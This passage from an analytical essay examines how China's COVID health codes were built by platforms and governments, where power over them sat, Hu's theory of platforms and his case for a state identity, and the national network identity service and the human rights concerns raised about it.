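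Article 24 would not have stopped them either, since two people had chosen whom to restrict and the software only carried out their order. National rules had already banned this kind of misuse in January 2021, as a health official pointed out in Zhang Zhihao's *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (2022). The missing safeguard was someone outside the city's chain of command who could see and block changes to the code. China has no independent data protection authority, and Xiaohan Zhang suggests that researchers look into creating one. In Zhengzhou, inspectors began investigating only after depositors complained online and to the press.

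## Governments, platforms and a state-issued digital identity

Officials in Zhengzhou could turn depositors' codes red because local governments controlled the rules, even where private companies had written the software. This division of labour began in the first week of February 2020 in Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where Alibaba is based.

### How the codes were built

Hangzhou had 113 confirmed cases at the time, 28 of them in Yuhang, and wanted its companies to reopen. According to Yun's *The Health Code's 'Long March'*, which is based on the work of Alibaba's engineers, Yuhang district assembled an online team on 3 February from Alibaba's cloud business, its workplace app DingTalk and Alipay. Four days later the "Yuhang Green Code" went live, and 269,000 people entered their details within 24 hours. The dates in Thornton's *When Grid Meets Web* differ by a day or so. On 6 February Hangzhou's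 Party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong, proposed a version for the whole city and wanted it the next day, but it took until 11 February.

Tencent, meanwhile, adapted the staff entry system at its Shenzhen headquarters and released a code for the city through WeChat on 9 February. Shenzhen had a city-wide code two days before Hangzhou, although Yuhang's was older than both. Shenzhen's code fits Hu's reading especially well because an office entry system checks whether the person at the door works there, and Tencent's engineers added a health condition to that check.

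Provinces soon wanted their own codes. On 13 February, an Alibaba engineer pledged to launch one for Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, within 48 hours. The day that code launched, the central government told Alibaba to speed up work on a national system. By 18 February, Zhejiang, Sichuan and Hainan had codes on Alipay, with 15 million users.

Hubei, the province around Wuhan, needed different rules because officials there wanted to know who could safely go out, while officials elsewhere mainly used red codes to find people to isolate. Yun describes how an Alibaba manager recruited more than 70 people, mostly from a list of developers stranded in the province, and gave them three days. They wrote rules for low-risk areas in four hours and for medium-risk areas in twelve. In high-risk areas they made a list of essential workers. A person with an unexplained fever got a red code in Wuhan and no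 code in the rest of Hubei.

The companies supplied engineers, software and, above all, users. Alibaba's version spread to more than 300 other cities and had over 900 million users, according to Sun and Wang. Governments supplied the authority to turn people away. They also supplied much of the data, including, according to Thornton, the concentration of cases in each area. The registration form for Zhejiang's code reflected this mixture. It showed an official statement where a commercial app would have put its terms of service, and users had to accept legal responsibility for false answers.

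Governments and platforms needed each other, but governments had the stronger position. Hubei's officials kept changing their requirements, and the engineers had to keep up. Cong points out in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* that a national "responsibility system" obliged technology companies to put their resources into epidemic control, which resembles the contracting-out relation in Hu's work on algorithms. Sun and Wang argue that, in return, Alibaba and Tencent gained a place in the public health system and official permission to collect data.

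It is less clear how much data the companies passed on. Both denied giving user data to officials. But Thornton cites a *New York Times* analysis of Hangzhou's health code, which found that the software sent each user's location and an identifying number to a server that the local police controlled.

### Whether power moved up or down

Sun and Wang argue that the codes strengthened the central government. One of them used Hangzhou's code every day from April to June 2020 and kept notes, while the other studied policy documents and press reports from outside China. They describe a national platform that connected provincial codes, common rules for coding and formatting data, and a shared database of confirmed and suspected cases. They use the term "digital deterritorialisation" to mean that a shared technical system reduces local governments' freedom to do things their own way.

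Thornton reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the epidemic pushed power down to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, which sit outside the formal state hierarchy. Their grid workers had no legal power to seal a building or stop a resident seeking medical help, but the health code let them control who came and went. Central coordination was also weak in practice. By the end of March 2020, people could open only seven provincial codes on the national platform through WeChat, and eighteen through Alipay. In Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi each had its own code, and complaints spread about "one person, six codes".

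Qi Tongjun, an official at Hangzhou's data bureau, thought that behind the talk of incompatible technology, local departments simply did not want to give up their data, because it gave them power.

Both findings can be true if setting a common framework is treated as a separate power from deciding what happens to a particular person. The central government set the goal of stopping infections, punished officials who missed it and standardised data formats. City governments wrote the rules for each colour, and neighbourhood staff decided whom to let through. The common format may even have given local staff more power, because they could now see a traveller's history from another province.

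But Sun and Wang go too far when they write of "the removal of local power". They studied the codes early on, partly through documents that set out what the central government intended. Thornton's article also covers the later years, and cites a Chinese news outlet that compared the rules for yellow codes in 98 places in 2022 and found no clear common standard. If the central government had taken control of the codes, Zhengzhou's officials could hardly have misused them as they did.

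Some local governments also kept what they had built. Shanghai removed the health status from its app but retained nearly everything else. Wuxi publicly deleted a billion pieces of health code data in March 2023, with an auditor and a notary present, but few places followed. The clearest case of an identity code replacing a health code is in Guangdong, where the police introduced a "residence code" (粤居码) in September 2022. It linked a resident's ID number and address to a QR code for entering libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton writes that it basically replaced the province's health code and was mandatory for registered residents, migrants and foreigners.

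### Hu's theory of platforms

In *从开放资源到基础服务* ("From Open Resources to Basic Services", 2019), Hu offers a theory of why companies came to run such systems before the epidemic. He argues that a platform consists of resources (such as goods and labour), data, algorithms and "basic services". He lists nine of these services, including payment, logistics, credit rating, dispute resolution and authentication. A marketplace needs them because strangers will not trade unless they can pay, deliver and find out who they are dealing with.

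Hu argues that private companies in China built many of these services because the existing infrastructure mostly served large businesses and the state enterprises running it were slow to respond to new technology. The law then confirmed and began to license what the companies had built. Small firms that could not afford to build their own service had to rent one from a large platform, often in exchange for data. Hu's article deals with businesses, but one can infer that Hangzhou was in a similar position when it relied on Alipay's accounts in February 2020.

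Hu calls the way platforms first grew their "illicit rise" (非法兴起). In his 2018 article on architecture, he describes internet companies competing with older industries for resources, turning social relationships into relationships of production, and then demanding legal recognition for the result. Large platforms came to behave like the businesses they had displaced. For example, video and music sites that once benefited from piracy bought up licensed works and became keen defenders of copyright.

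Governments asked for the health code, so it was not itself an illicit rise. But it depended on accounts that had grown in that way, and the rules again came later, with national standards arriving more than two months after the first codes.

By 2024 Hu had extended the theory to government. Sharma's review of Hu's book, *Digital Architecture and Law*, explains that the "platform-type state" (平台型国家) adopts the architecture it regulates. It pools data to strengthen the central government and turns the country into a single, multi-tiered administrative platform. The health codes only partly fit this description. They had the tiers and the pooled data, but Qi's colleagues were evidently reluctant to give the central government that data.

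### The case for a state-issued identity

Hu's proposed remedy for the power of platforms is an identity that the state provides and every platform accepts. Judging by Sharma's review and the two earlier articles, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Platforms lock in users and their data, because each company controls the accounts to which the data is attached.
2. Competition law cannot undo this.
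3. A common identity would let people, and the data and labour that come with them, move between platforms.
4. The state can be trusted to hold that identity.

The first premise is well supported. Hu's 2018 article discusses whether users of the microblog Weibo may let a rival app copy everything they have written there, and whether people can ever fully delete an account. User agreements generally require people to accept every term or leave. People whose customers, friends or ratings are all on one platform lose a lot by leaving.

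Hu supports the second premise with the "3Q War", a long dispute between Tencent and the security software company Qihoo 360. China's Supreme People's Court rejected Qihoo's competition claim in 2014 because it did not find Tencent dominant in instant messaging. According to Sharma, Hu uses the case to argue that courts struggle to measure dominance online. One case does not prove that competition law must fail, and lawmakers could change how courts assess dominance. In 2019 Hu preferred other remedies, including looser licensing and letting users move their data between platforms. By 2024 his argument gave the state a considerably larger role.

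The third premise has a gap. A common identity lets a driver sign in to a second ride-hailing app, but it does not transfer five years of good ratings from the first. The first company still holds those ratings, and someone would have to make it hand them over. Hu's wider programme of "interconnection" (互联互通) between platforms might do that.

Sharma concentrates on the fourth premise. Hu's plan works only if the state has no interests of its own, and Hu accepts that it has some. Sharma expects a government to put its legitimacy and security ahead of the free movement of data. The Chinese state also has an economic interest in data, because it declared data a factor of production in 2020 and began creating tradable property rights in it in 2022. A state that profits from data has some of the same motives as the platforms. On this view, a single state identity would be the "purest version"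 of the digital fief that Hu wants to break up.

This is a strong objection, even if one accepts Hu's Marxist view of the platforms. It means that the state needs outside checks for the same reasons the platforms do, and Sharma reports none in Hu's proposal. It doesn't show that the platforms would be better custodians.

Hu anticipates the fear of surveillance and, according to Sharma, responds that states have shifted from severe punishment to prevention. This may make the state seem gentler, but prevention requires authorities to watch people who have done nothing wrong. It also harmed the depositors who could not travel to Zhengzhou.

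### The national network identity service

China has had a form of state-issued digital identity since 2023. The Ministry of Public Security filed patents for it in 2015 and 2016 and released a pilot app in Apple's app store in June 2023, according to the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and politics. In his 2024 interview, Hu compared the service to the ministry's older CTID system and said the two were running side by side. The patents came years before the epidemic, and there is no good evidence that the service grew out of the health code.

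In May 2025, six government departments issued the measures that govern the service, effective 15 July. A *net number* (网号) is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person's identity but doesn't reveal it. A *net certificate* (网证) is the credential that carries the number, along with identity information that others cannot read directly. Anyone with a valid identity document may apply, though a parent or guardian must apply for a child under fourteen.

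Suppose someone opens an account with a shopping site that must by law verify its users' identities. They choose the state service, which checks their identity and tells the site whether they passed. If the law does not require the site to keep identity documents, the site receives only that result and may not ask for a name or ID number unless the law provides for it or the user agrees. If the law does require the site to keep such details, the service may pass on the minimum with the user's consent.

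Using the state-issued digital identity is voluntary for both individuals and platforms. Platforms that join must give equal treatment to people who prove their identity in other ways, and government departments must keep other methods available. The service may collect only the data it needs for authentication and may not use it for anything else without separate consent. But laws and administrative regulations can override that limit, and the service need not tell users how it handles their data where the law requires secrecy. The police ministry and the internet regulator are responsible for the service and also punish breaches of the measures that govern it.

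Uptake has grown quickly. By May 2025 the app had 16 million downloads and 6 million people had applied for a digital identity. In July 2026 the ministry's cybersecurity bureau reported 90 million downloads, 40 million applicants and 280 million authentications across more than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites. WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state banks accept the digital identity. Most people evidently still get by without it, since 40 million is under 4% of China's 1.1 billion internet users, and authentications average about seven per applicant.

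Government services may change that. In November 2026 China National Radio reported that Chongqing's police accepted the digital identity for 38 online services, including replacement ID cards and certificates of no criminal record. The state now checks users' identities, but they still reach these services through a mini-program inside Alipay, a private company's app.

The same month, eleven departments published rules on "decentralised" digital identity, which take effect on 1 March 2027, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The rules cover organisations and industrial equipment as well as people, and encourage the use of these identities for AI agents. The police will verify individuals partly through the national service. An organisation can then issue a digital credential that states a fact about a user, and the user can show it to others.

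These credentials could help fill the gap in Hu's third premise, since a ride-hailing company could certify a driver's rating in a form that its competitors would accept. However, the rules only encourage organisations to join, and a company has little reason to help its best drivers leave. The system is also less decentralised than its name suggests, because an operator authorised by the internet regulator will run the blockchain it depends on.

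### Hu and the service's critics

Hu's judgement of the draft measures in 2024 was more modest than the proposal in his book. He called the net number "one more entrance" alongside the phone number and the big platforms' accounts. He expected it to make little difference to most people, who had already registered with the apps they used every day. It might reduce leaks of phone numbers and help parents prove a child's age in disputes over games and payments to livestreamers.

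He also saw that moving authentication to the state would give the state more work. A buyer who wants to sue over fake goods bought online has been able to get the seller's phone number from the platform and then ask the telecom operator for the seller's name. If the seller registered with a net number, neither company could identify them, and the buyer would have to go to the national service. The final measures do not set out a procedure for such requests.

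Human rights groups had more serious worries. In their joint statement *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD) and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, warn that registered users would give the government access to "their entire digital trail". Applicants scan their faces and submit their ID cards, so the police can identify them even though the number hides their identity from platforms.

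Hu had replied to a similar concern by pointing to the app's privacy policy, which covered documents, faces, passwords and device information but not what people do on other services. That is a fair answer to the claim about an entire trail, but a service that confirms someone's identity to a bank, a hospital and a social network presumably has a record of when each of them asked. Such a record could be revealing even without any messages or purchases in it. The measures protect users much less from the state than from platforms, and journalists and activists have good reason to fear such a record.

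CHRD and ARTICLE 19 also fear that officials could silence a critic on all platforms at once by revoking one certificate. At present, a person banned from Weibo can still use other platforms. The two groups compare the power to revoke a certificate to the health code's control over movement, but don't claim that one system came from the other. Critics of the draft soon faced ordinary censorship. Lao Dongyan's Weibo account was suspended after she warned that the draft's real purpose was to control what people do online, and a philosophy professor permanently lost his account.

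The measures don't provide for revoking a certificate as a punishment, and revocation would have limited effect while people could still sign in by phone. So the danger depends largely on whether other ways of signing in remain available. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 expected the service to become essential in practice, and more than 80 apps had begun to test it within days of the draft. The China Media Project noticed that a television guide on how to apply mentioned only once, in passing, that people had a choice. By July 2026, 25 laws, regulations and policy documents referred to the service, and some encouraged organisations to use it first.

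Hu thought compulsion unlikely because it would cost too much, and said that a true digital ID card would require the national legislature to amend the law on identity cards. The low uptake so far supports his view. But the health code suggests that neither obstacle can be relied on, since it became a condition of daily life within weeks although no law clearly required anyone to have one. Hu also said that a sudden public emergency might change how the state uses the net number.
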